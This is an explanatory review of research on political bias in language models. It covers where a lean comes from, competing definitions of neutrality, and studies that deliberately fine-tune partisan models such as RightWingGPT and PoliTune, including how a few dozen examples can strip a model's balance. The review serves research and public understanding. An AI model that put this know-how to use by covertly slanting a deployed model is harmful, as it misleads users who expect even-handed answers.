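# Can political objectivity be engineered into language models, and is a bias harder to remove than to add?

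## What political objectivity means for a language model, and why a bias might be easier to add than to remove

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models, and people now ask them about abortion, immigration and taxes. The answers can have a political lean, meaning that they consistently tend towards one political side, whether or not this is justified. Most tests find a lean in most models, usually to the left in the American sense. Developers say they want even-handed models, and since July 2025 the US government has demanded neutrality in the AI it buys.

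Political bias in chatbots is a concern because their answers may influence people's political views. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people talked about politics with several chatbots. The chatbots were told to include their own subjective thoughts, but not to persuade anyone. The conversations still made people of every political orientation more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points.

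Whether a developer can train a political lean out of a model, and whether that is harder than training one in, depend on where the lean comes from.

### How a model comes to have a lean

Most companies keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models from the first stage of training to the last.

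Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, the larger Olmo 3 model learned to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, using about 5.5 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and other sources. Two much shorter stages of the same kind followed. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. If the text is a question about tariffs, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions as if continuing an exam paper.

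A language model can develop a political lean without anyone intending it. If its training text describes a policy mostly in one side's words, a model that predicts that text well will tend to use those words too. The training text may well be lopsided. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared four open pre-training datasets and found that their political stances lean in broadly the same direction.

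The best evidence on when bias develops during training concerns social stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. It tested which sentence each copy rated as more probable in pairs such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. In a small Olmo 2 model, the preference for the stereotype rose most steeply in roughly the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also acquiring basic language ability, and then stayed roughly level to the end. The preference was stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text. Stereotypes differ from political views, but a process that learns which words go together would probably pick up political associations too.

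Post-training is the later training that turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which here means further training on a small, chosen set of requests with good answers. Preference training comes next. The developer supplies pairs of answers with a judgment on which is better, and the model shifts towards the better kind. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the judgments, a separate reward model learns to score answers as those people would, and its scores are used to train the main model. Another version, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Olmo 3 went through fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. For the larger model, pre-training and the two short stages that followed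 it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the published training stages of an Olmo 3.1 chat model. The preference was flat in the base model and after fine-tuning, then jumped at direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers. A sister model built for long reasoning went through the same stages and never acquired the preference. In its DPO data, answers were ranked by the quality of their reasoning, while in the chat model's data they were ranked by how an assistant should behave. If political preferences work the same way, which is uncertain, the tastes of whoever compares the answers can enter a model during DPO.

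Post-training also makes models give neutral answers more often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on political questions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for a Gemma model, from 0% to 11.4% for a Llama model and from 5.1% to 16.2% for a Qwen model.

The last stage is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It involves no training, and a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic, which used system prompts to tell its model, Claude, to avoid subjective political questions. The paper adds that such instructions work poorly against implicit bias and coded language.

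### Four things people call objectivity

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise tariffs on imported steel.

One kind of objectivity is to state no opinion. A chatbot can do this and still favor one side through emphasis, for example by writing four paragraphs about what tariffs cost car buyers and one line about their effect on steel towns.

Presenting both sides may not fix this, because a model can still present one side badly, for instance by giving only the weakest argument for tariffs and then rebutting it.

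A different test compares a model's answers across conversations. It uses paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the political side they concern, such as requests for speeches for and against higher steel tariffs. A model treats the pair equally if it writes two rousing speeches, even though each states an opinion and gives only one side, or if it declines both requests. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) build their measures on this idea in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, comparing the rhetoric and depth of the two answers.

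Political objectivity can also mean accuracy. If the best studies find that domestic buyers pay most of a steel tariff, an accurate answer has to include that finding, and opponents of tariffs will like the answer better than supporters do. If the same studies also find that tariffs save some jobs in steel mills, an answer that reports only the first finding contains no false sentence but omits evidence in favor of tariffs.

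Stray uses this last point to reject "objectivity" as a goal for developers. A writer can mislead with only true statements, by leaving facts out, choosing convenient examples or framing them to favor one side, so somebody must still decide which facts matter. He also rejects the goal that a model should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train a model until conversations with it didn't change anyone's vote, but that model would have to withhold good arguments whenever they were likely to persuade someone.

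Of the four, equal treatment is the easiest to test, because the tester can compare two answers without first deciding who is right about tariffs. It also best fits what most people mean when they complain of political bias, which is that opposing sides are treated unequally. From here on, "balance" and "objectivity" both mean treating comparable people, claims and requests from opposing political sides equally in substance, tone and willingness to help. A true claim and a false one are not comparable merely because a Democrat makes one and a Republican makes the other.

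### An impossible ideal and its approximations

Fisher and colleagues argue, partly from political philosophy, that no model can be fully neutral. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so adopting it means taking a position. Moderate views are political too, and staying silent favours whichever side is stronger. And nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to discern.

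The other part is technical. People write and select the training data and rate the model's answers, and their politics influence this work, often without their noticing. A model's wording also depends partly on chance, so even a model that was neutral on average could sometimes give a slanted answer.

Their conclusion is milder than their title. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's overall behaviour, and one to the full range of available systems.

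| Level | Technique | What it involves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | Can confuse, or seem to endorse the status quo |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Setting out all reasonable views | Long answers; someone must decide what is reasonable |
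| Answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Same treatment for every user and every side | No room for personal advice |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own politics | Can entrench what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's known biases | Reveals the biases without removing them |
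| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leans | Contradictory answers, and room for unsafe systems |

Some of these techniques have conflicting aims. Uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality are opposites, and a company that claims to pursue neutrality could mean either.

The impossibility argument shows that no answer will look neutral from every standpoint. This is a bigger problem for complete neutrality than for balance, because a developer can aim for equally good speeches for and against tariffs without finding such an answer. But she still has to decide which requests make a fair pair, and that decision raises the same problem. For example, the counterpart of a speech for vaccine mandates could be a speech against mandates or a speech against vaccines.

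### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, offers a definition that leaves this decision to the public. Under it, a model asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. People can approve of an answer they disagree with if they think it treats them fairly. He calls this standard maximum equal approval and presents it as a numerical version of Wikipedia's rule that articles should take a neutral point of view.

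*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this mathematically. Each side's approval of an answer, s₁ and s₂, is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer lies on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. The frontier condition is needed because an answer that both sides detested equally would otherwise count as perfectly neutral.

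They then tested the definition with 7,434 Americans on 20 contested issues. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five models each gave their ordinary answer, and GPT-5.4 was asked to write three more, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs. Participants did not know which model had written which answer.

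GPT's ordinary answers had an approval score of 0.72 from the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from the conservative side. Its balanced answers scored 0.69 and 0.68. They came out as the neutral answer on 60% of the issues, while the next best did so on 15%. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to engineer balance, because the researchers got these answers by asking for a format, without retraining anything, and liberal approval fell by 0.03.

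Grok's results show why the definition includes the frontier. Its ordinary answers had almost no gap, with scores of 0.60 and 0.61, yet they were on the frontier for only one issue in twenty. On the other issues, different answers pleased some people more without pleasing anyone less.

A balanced format has limits. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read the balanced answer instead of one from their own side, and the researchers attribute such drops to readers who objected to any inclusion of the other side. A more basic objection is that readers' approval doesn't make an answer true. Stray and colleagues expect readers to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they chose questions of value over questions of fact and did not test this. Someone must also decide which views count as a side. Stray would include,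 roughly, views that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he concedes that this decision may be the hardest part of the idea.

### Fewer refusals or more balance

Public arguments about "censored" or "woke" chatbots tend to conflate two complaints. One is that a model refuses too much, meaning it declines requests wholly or in part, and the other is that it favours a side. A less restricted model refuses less and a more balanced model treats opposing sides alike, but a model can have either property without the other.

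In the tariff example, a model that declines to write either speech is heavily restricted but balanced, while a model that writes a stirring speech for one side and a string of caveats for the other is unrestricted but biased. If a model declines only the speech against tariffs, removing its refusals may improve balance, because the bias came from refusing one side. Fisher and colleagues also warn that one-sided refusal can bias a whole system.

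They also report that GPT-4o refused all 30 harmful political questions, while Meta's Llama 3.3 engaged with 30% of them and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 83%. On questions of political opinion, R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of answers and Llama in about 8%, whereas GPT-4o set out several views 99.3% of the time. So the two least restricted models were also more slanted. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same research, reports this pattern for openly released models across a set of ten. I would not rely on GPT-4o's lead, though.

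 GPT-4o also did the grading, and human checkers agreed with its labels 75% of the time.

A newer and larger study, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), separates even-handedness from willingness to answer more clearly. In it, 11 models wrote for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and another model graded 12,318 pairs of responses, judging 14.5% of them unequal. Every model was least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. That includes four models that almost never refused, with at most one refusal in 6,720 responses, so refusals cannot explain why they did worse on those topics.

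### The asymmetry claim

When Meta announced in April 2025 that it wanted to remove bias from its models, Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) called the task "harder — and more dangerous — than it looks". A more specific claim, the asymmetry claim, is that removing an existing political lean from a model is harder than adding a new one. This combines four claims, about the target, the data, the side effects and the checking, and some could be true while the rest are false.

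A developer can make a model right-wing by pushing its answers in one direction, which a party platform will supply. Making a model balanced requires knowing where to stop on each issue, and the direction of the correction may vary by issue. Stray and colleagues found that most models' ordinary answers pleased liberals more overall, but that on school vouchers and hate speech most of them pleased conservatives more. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty hardly followed the liberal-conservative divide. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where a model's supposedly neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against a position. The language of the request accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. The effect of a language also changed from topic to topic, so no fixed correction would work. Maximum equal approval gives developers a definite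 target, but finding it takes many ratings, and the Berkeley study needed 208,152 of them to score 1,600 answers.

Training examples for removing a bias are also harder to find than examples for adding one, because partisan text is common and text that both sides accept as fair is scarcer. This argument is weaker than it used to be, because a current model can evidently write balanced answers on request, and a developer could train on those.

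A related argument concerns the amount of data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pre-training behaviour, which they attribute to the far greater size of the pre-training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the idea and reports that models lose alignment more easily than they acquire it. If a left lean comes from pre-training, both removing it and adding a right lean mean working against that pull. The argument predicts that changes away from the pre-training text will be fragile, whether they add a bias or remove one, so it supports the claim that adding is easier only when the added bias matches the lean of that text.

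Reducing one bias can have side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) applied four bias-reduction methods to ten models, targeting bias about race, religion, gender and profession one at a time. The targeted bias sometimes shrank, but often another kind grew or the model became less coherent. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) found a similar trade-off in Japanese, where instructions that reduced social bias tended to lower accuracy on questions of cultural common sense.

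The damage does not seem inevitable. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that cut stereotype scores by 12 to 16 points on four models and changed a measure of language ability by less than 1.5 points, although most of the methods it was compared with did worse. All three studies concern social bias, and none measured the damage from adding a bias of the same size. They show that removing a bias can damage a model, but not that it does more damage than adding one.

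The strongest reason to think a bias is harder to remove than to add seems to be that removal is harder to verify. A few slanted answers can show that a model is biased, but showing that it has no bias would require checking its answers to every possible request. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variation in their measurements was between differently worded requests to the same model, on the same topic and in the same language. Their grading models also disagreed, with three of them putting the share of even-handed pairs anywhere from 85.9% to 97.2%.

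The format of a test can matter as much as its wording. Many older studies used forced-choice tests, in which the model must agree, disagree or pick one option and can't weigh both sides. A model that does well on such a test may not do well in ordinary conversation. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from outside politics. Fine-tuning reduced a bias against a dialect when the model judged one speaker at a time, but when the model compared two speakers directly, the bias shrank for some traits and grew for others, including intelligence and laziness.

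An average bias score can also hide larger variation in particular kinds of bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten existing versions of one model that differed only in their random starting point. The overall bias score varied by about 4 points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19. A model's answers may also improve without its internals changing. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training left partisan structure intact inside one model whose behaviour had become neutral.

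### Three topics and one dial

A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows how the target could cause trouble even if everything else went well. A model's lean on each topic is scored from −1 (left) to +1 (right), with 0 as balance. The model starts at −0.6 on one topic, −0.3 on another and −0.1 on a third, and training moves its score on every topic by the same amount.

| | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | Average |
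|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| Shift of +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.67 |
| Shift of +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.07 |

Making the model right-wing is easy, since any shift above +0.6 is enough. A shift of +0.4 brings the model close to balance on average, but it leaves topic A on the left and puts topic C well to the right.

With some tolerance, a topic could count as balanced if its score is within 0.15 of zero. Topic A would then need a shift of at least +0.45, but any shift above +0.25 would push topic C out of that range. No uniform shift can balance both, because their scores are 0.5 apart and the range is only 0.3 wide. A single shift would be enough if all the topics' scores started within 0.3 of one another.

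The comparison makes the asymmetry claim look slightly stronger than it is, because "right-wing" covers half the scale while "balanced" covers only a narrow strip in the middle. Removal is harder in this example because balance requires more precision. A partisan who tried to place every topic within 0.15 of +0.5 would fail for the same reason.

The example also assumes that one number can measure a political lean, that scores on different topics are comparable, that everyone agrees where zero is, and, most importantly, that training shifts the scores on every topic equally. There is some reason to take the last assumption seriously. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to locate a partisan direction in a model's internal activity, and steering the model along that direction changed what it wrote.

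Other results suggest that a model can have several biases that vary separately. In the experiments of Yahia and colleagues, post-training strengthened stereotypes about professions in two model families and weakened them in a third, while it slightly weakened stereotypes about race in all three. Grok's near-zero average in the Berkeley study resembles the bottom row of the table, since its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

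If a developer can shift each topic separately, she can bring all three to zero with shifts of +0.6, +0.3 and +0.1. But she must then measure every topic that users might raise, in every language they might use. The example doesn't show whether real developers can shift topics separately. Answering that requires evidence from models that people have tried to shift, beginning with those they made partisan on purpose.

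## RightWingGPT and PoliTune: giving a model a partisan lean

In January 2023, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires, and its answers scored as left-leaning on 14 of them. He then built a model with the opposite lean, RightWingGPT, to show how cheaply it could be done.

Rozado (2023) describes in *Danger in the Machine* how he built RightWingGPT from Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. He collected 354 right-leaning answers to questionnaire items and 224 longer answers to political questions, drawing partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He used another OpenAI model to reword the questions and enlarge the set, apparently to about 5,000 examples, the figure in a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*. He then fine-tuned Davinci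 through OpenAI's paid developer service. The computing cost less than $300, including trials and testing. RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers on questionnaires that he had kept out of the training data.

Rozado also had to decide what "right-wing" meant. He wanted his model to favour low taxes, traditional families and a bigger defence budget, and to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism. Many American conservatives would object to that trade-off, but this didn't matter, because someone building a partisan model can define its positions without anyone else's agreement.

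Rozado later made a new pair of models from the chat model GPT-3.5-Turbo. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that RightWingGPT's training text included *National Review* and LeftWingGPT's included *The New Yorker*, and that training cost about $2,000 in total. Rozado was also working with a political philosopher on using AI to bridge political divisions, according to Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT*. He aimed a third model, DepolarizingGPT, at the middle of the political spectrum.

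The second RightWingGPT is better evidence on the asymmetry claim than the first. Rozado tested GPT-3.5 in a larger study of chat models and found most of them left of centre. A right-wing version of such a model has to lose a left lean before it can gain a right one, and this evidently cost little. That fits the idea that the hard part of removing a bias is knowing where to stop.

### PoliTune: from posts to preference pairs

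Rozado chose many of his first examples by hand. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, handed most of that work to a language model. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social and left-leaning posts from political forums on Reddit, and gave them to Llama 3 70B, a large open model from Meta, which processed them in four steps:

1. It discarded posts that were of poor quality or did not fit the intended side.
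2. For each remaining post, it wrote a request to which the post could be the answer.
3. It wrote a new answer to the same request, on the intended side but in tidier prose.
4. It wrote an answer from the opposing side.

The first two steps produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for ordinary fine-tuning. The last two produced pairs for DPO, 2,800 for the right-wing version and 2,300 for the left-wing one.

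The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both small enough to train on a single graphics card. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before. Let Δ₊ be the amount by which the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since the start, and Δ₋ the same for the rejected answer. Training tries to reduce

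loss = −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly a given gap counts. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. The pull weakens as the gap grows, but it never reverses, so nothing in the formula marks a point at which the model has become partisan enough. This suits someone who wants a partisan. Someone who wants balance needs different pairs, in which the preferred answer is itself balanced, or a different reward, as in Political Consistency Training.

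To measure the result, Agiza and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to five prompts, such as a request for the model's opinion of Donald Trump, from 0 (left) to 20 (right). They also used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that turns agreement with about 60 statements into an economic score and a social score. Both measures moved right after training on the right-wing data and left after training on the left-wing data. Training on raw text without the matching requests worked less well.

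Training on preference pairs with DPO also improved the writing. Asked about inflation and unemployment, a Llama trained on the posts answered "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy", while the DPO version gave a full paragraph of argument.

But the pairs trained the model on more than opinions. In one pair, about how to check whether a source is credible, the preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Training on that pair pushes a model away from cross-checking as well as from the *New York Times*. Agiza and colleagues judged quality by comparing sample answers, which can't show how the new lean affected accuracy. Studies of bias removal often measure such effects, so removal may look more damaging than addition partly because researchers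 have looked harder for the damage.

### A few dozen examples

PoliTune used thousands of examples, but far fewer may be enough. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Wachter, Radloff and colleagues made left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and of a very small Llama model. They based the training examples on a 12-item psychological scale of social and economic conservatism, with answers of one or two sentences. Training the left-wing Llama took 16 examples and the right-wing one 33, each repeated 20 times. Using OpenAI's models cost less than $10.

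Each model then responded in its own words to 105 political statements, and the researchers repeated this 105 times. Another model sorted the responses into degrees of agreement and disagreement, with a separate category for responses that took no side. The original GPT-3.5 took no side 93% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the left-wing version and 1.7% for the right-wing version. For Llama, the share fell from 55% to 4% in the left-wing version and 13% in the right-wing version. Among the responses that did take a side, the two partisan versions of each model fell on opposite sides of the original.

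Fine-tuning on a few dozen blunt answers undid most of the reticence that post-training had given these models. Anyone who can fine-tune a carefully balanced model may likewise be able to unbalance it in an afternoon.

The study by Wachter and colleagues is weaker evidence that a small training set produces a broad ideology. They built the test statements on the same psychological scale as the training examples, so both cover issues such as abortion, welfare and guns. A model could do well by applying its training answers to reworded statements. The researchers did not test other issues, such as foreign policy or the environment.

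### Belief, mimicry and free writing

A model that gives partisan answers to questionnaires might have learned only how to answer them. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to distinguish mimicry from a deeper change by testing whether a model still expressed an ideology when the prompt did not name it.

Researchers collected 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians and sorted the politicians into five groups, from progressive left to conservative right, by the bills they had co-sponsored. They used these statements and other political text to train five versions each of Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3. The trained models then ranked political statements, answered questionnaires and decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills from the US Congress.

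Fine-tuning had a large effect on the models' questionnaire answers. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10, the progressive and centrist versions were 7.4 points apart. The gap was 2.4 points when the researchers only told the original models which ideology to adopt. Giving the fine-tuned models the same instruction added little. Versions with neighbouring positions scored much closer together. The right-wing and conservative-right versions differed by 1.9 points and the two left-wing versions by 1.0, and neither difference was statistically significant.

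The results on bill votes are weaker. Paschalides and colleagues turned each model's choices into an ideology score and compared it with the scores of real legislators from the same group. They describe a score within one standard deviation of the group's average as a good match. By that rule, the original models with an ideology in the prompt and the fine-tuned models without one each matched in 7 of 15 cases. The fine-tuned models were closer on average, missing by 1.0 standard deviations rather than about 1.3, and under a looser threshold in the paper's results they matched in 13 cases, compared with 8 for the original models. "Belief" seems too strong a word for this. The training prompts also told the models to reflect only their own political views, which was an instruction to be partisan, though it didn't specify a side.

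None of those tasks is free writing. The best evidence on free writing comes from Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), in which his left-wing and right-wing models wrote policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Another model judged the recommendations to be mostly on the intended side, and the tone towards 290 politicians, judges and journalists also matched the intended lean.

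The models' vocabulary changed less evenly. Rozado counted two-word phrases that one party uses much more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "southern border" for Republicans. LeftWingGPT strongly favoured the Democratic phrases, while RightWingGPT favoured the Republican ones only slightly. Rozado speculates that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. Another possibility is that fine-tuning changed the model's stated opinions more thoroughly than the word habits it had picked up in pre-training. The lean still carried over into free writing on openly political subjects. If the goal is only to move a model to the intended side, adding a lean is about as easy as the questionnaires suggest.

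### Neutral text moves the scores too

The questionnaires have a further problem. For *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on eight datasets. Four were political, including news articles and political questions and answers. The other four, which included film reviews, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers, should have been irrelevant to politics. They then ran the Political Compass Test under many prompts and settings, which gave 2,693 results.

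Neutral text significantly changed a model's economic or social score in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political text did so in 24 of 32. The size of the change varied widely. Mathematics problems moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points, while political questions and answers moved it by 0.4. Film reviews barely changed Gemma's economic score, but political news moved it by 1.5 points.

The content of training text does make a difference. The political datasets did not all argue for one side (the news articles came from left, right and centre), so they gave the model no consistent lean to learn. In PoliTune, training the same model on data with opposite leanings moved it in opposite directions, which a general disturbance from fine-tuning would not reliably do. But a modest shift on a questionnaire is weak evidence that the content caused it unless the researcher also trains a comparison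 model on non-political text, such as film reviews.

This matters more for removing a lean than for adding one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a left-leaning model on balanced text and its score moves towards the centre. The balance of the text may have caused the change, or any fine-tuning might have done it. A developer adding a lean can rule out the second explanation by training another copy of the model in the opposite direction, as Rozado did and as Agiza and colleagues did. Balanced text has no opposite to train on, so a developer removing a lean needs a neutral comparison and a better test.

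### Spillover between topics

Fine-tuning a model on one political topic also changes its answers on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four small Llama and Qwen models. They used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

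For each topic, they trained a left-wing copy and a right-wing copy of the same model. They then ran the same text through both and compared the activity of individual neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. A neuron's score was the square root of its average squared difference in activity between the two copies. They classed neurons that scored highly on all six topics as general political neurons, which made up about 4.35% of the total. They classed the other neurons that scored highly on a topic as specific to that topic, and these made up about 0.65%.

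To check that these neurons affected the answers, the researchers copied their activity from a right-wing model into the original model as it generated text. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved answers to the right across the topics, while copying that of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected that topic, with small shifts elsewhere.

Their remedy, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons during fine-tuning so that only the rest of the model can change. The table shows how far Llama 3.1 8B's stance on the other topics moved after right-wing training on each topic. Stances range from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

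| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Freezing random neurons did not help, which suggests that the neurons the method identified do contribute to the spillover. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6% for this model and about 20% for the other three. The 20.6% seems to be the absolute drop, from 0.63 to 0.42 on average, which is about a third of the original spillover. The training still moved the model on its intended topic, and measures of language quality changed little. However, most of the spillover remained, including almost all of it for science.

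The size of these shifts may not carry over to ordinary conversations. The test prompt asked the models to write from a politically leaning perspective. The grading model could also label an answer only left or right, so a slight change in emphasis could flip the label.

Spillover makes a general lean easier to add, because training on crime also changes what the model writes about immigration. It also makes correction harder, as in the earlier example where one dial controlled three topics. In these models the six topics were only partly linked, and freezing neurons reduced the spillover but didn't eliminate it.

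### What a score in the middle means

Rozado's moderate model is the closest this early work comes to a deliberate attempt at balance. He presented it in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, where he also gave 24 chat models 11 questionnaires. Most of the questionnaires placed most of the models left of centre, but the Nolan Test rated most of them moderate, so the same model can be rated left of centre or moderate depending on the questionnaire.

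The published paper (2024) also covers five base models, which scored near the centre. Rozado calls these results inconclusive because the models often answered incoherently. If a questionnaire has about as many left-wing statements as right-wing ones, random answers cancel out, so a base model that barely understands the task will look moderate. The scores therefore don't establish that pre-training is neutral or that companies add the lean afterwards.

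Rozado's later tests support the doubt. In 2025 he measured base models by their free writing and found that their word choice, policy recommendations and tone towards public figures all leaned slightly left. Those texts were also often incoherent, which could obscure a real lean or create the appearance of one. The base-model scores therefore don't show whether the lean begins in the pre-training data. Rozado accepts that it might, and that it might become visible only after fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions.

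DepolarizingGPT raises the same difficulty, because its place on the political spectrum is an average, which can hide opposite leans on different topics. Rozado offers the model as evidence that fine-tuning can steer a model to a chosen place on that spectrum, but his 2025 tests of free writing included only LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, not the moderate model. Fine-tuning toward the middle may well have been as cheap as fine-tuning toward either side, but finding out whether DepolarizingGPT was balanced would have required testing it with paired prompts, topic by topic.

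## The political content of open training data

Rozado couldn't determine from questionnaires whether a model's political lean begins in pre-training. Another approach is to examine the training text, but few companies publish it. The Allen Institute releases the data behind its Olmo models, and Tanise Ceron and colleagues used it in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* to count left-leaning and right-leaning documents at each stage of training.

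The first version of their study, from September 2025, covered Olmo 2. The revised version covers Olmo 3 and adds two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pre-training data do not overlap with Olmo's. The researchers examined RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages, for Falcon, and the Pile, a mixed collection, for Pythia.

### Counting left and right

The main pre-training set for Olmo 2 is 22.4 terabytes, far too much to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues drew a random sample of about 300,000 documents in a single pass, giving every document the same chance of selection. They excluded code and non-English text. They also sampled the smaller, more heavily filtered set used late in pre-training and the fine-tuning examples, and they kept all the English documents in the preference data.

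In the revised version, two open language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, neutral or right. They were instructed to consider its vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), its positions, and what it covered or left out. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the left or right label was used. If one chose left and the other chose right, Gemma's label was used.

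The researchers tested both models on 2,923 American news articles with human labels. Qwen correctly identified 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, and Gemma identified 50% and 68%. When either model labeled an article as left- or right-leaning, the label was correct 81% to 87% of the time. Both often misclassified left-leaning articles as neutral, so the study may well undercount left-leaning text.

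False alarms, where the classifier marks a neutral document as left or right, are harder to assess. About 61% of the test articles had a political lean, while the classifier found one in about 5% of the pre-training documents. When nearly all documents are neutral, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of those marked left or right. Because the test used news articles, it can't show which side these errors favour in recipes, blogs and product pages.

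The table gives the results for Olmo 2, which come from an earlier classifier.

| Olmo 2 training set | Documents classified | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | 299,915 | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Late pre-training | 200,000 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference training | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

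In the revised version, the pre-training sets for the three model families have between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The ratio is about 6.3 in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and 4.5 in its preference data. About 2.5% of documents in these two sets have a political lean, compared with 5.4% in pre-training data. The ratios are lower than Olmo 2's at every stage, but the researchers changed both the data and the classifier, so the newer text may not be more balanced.

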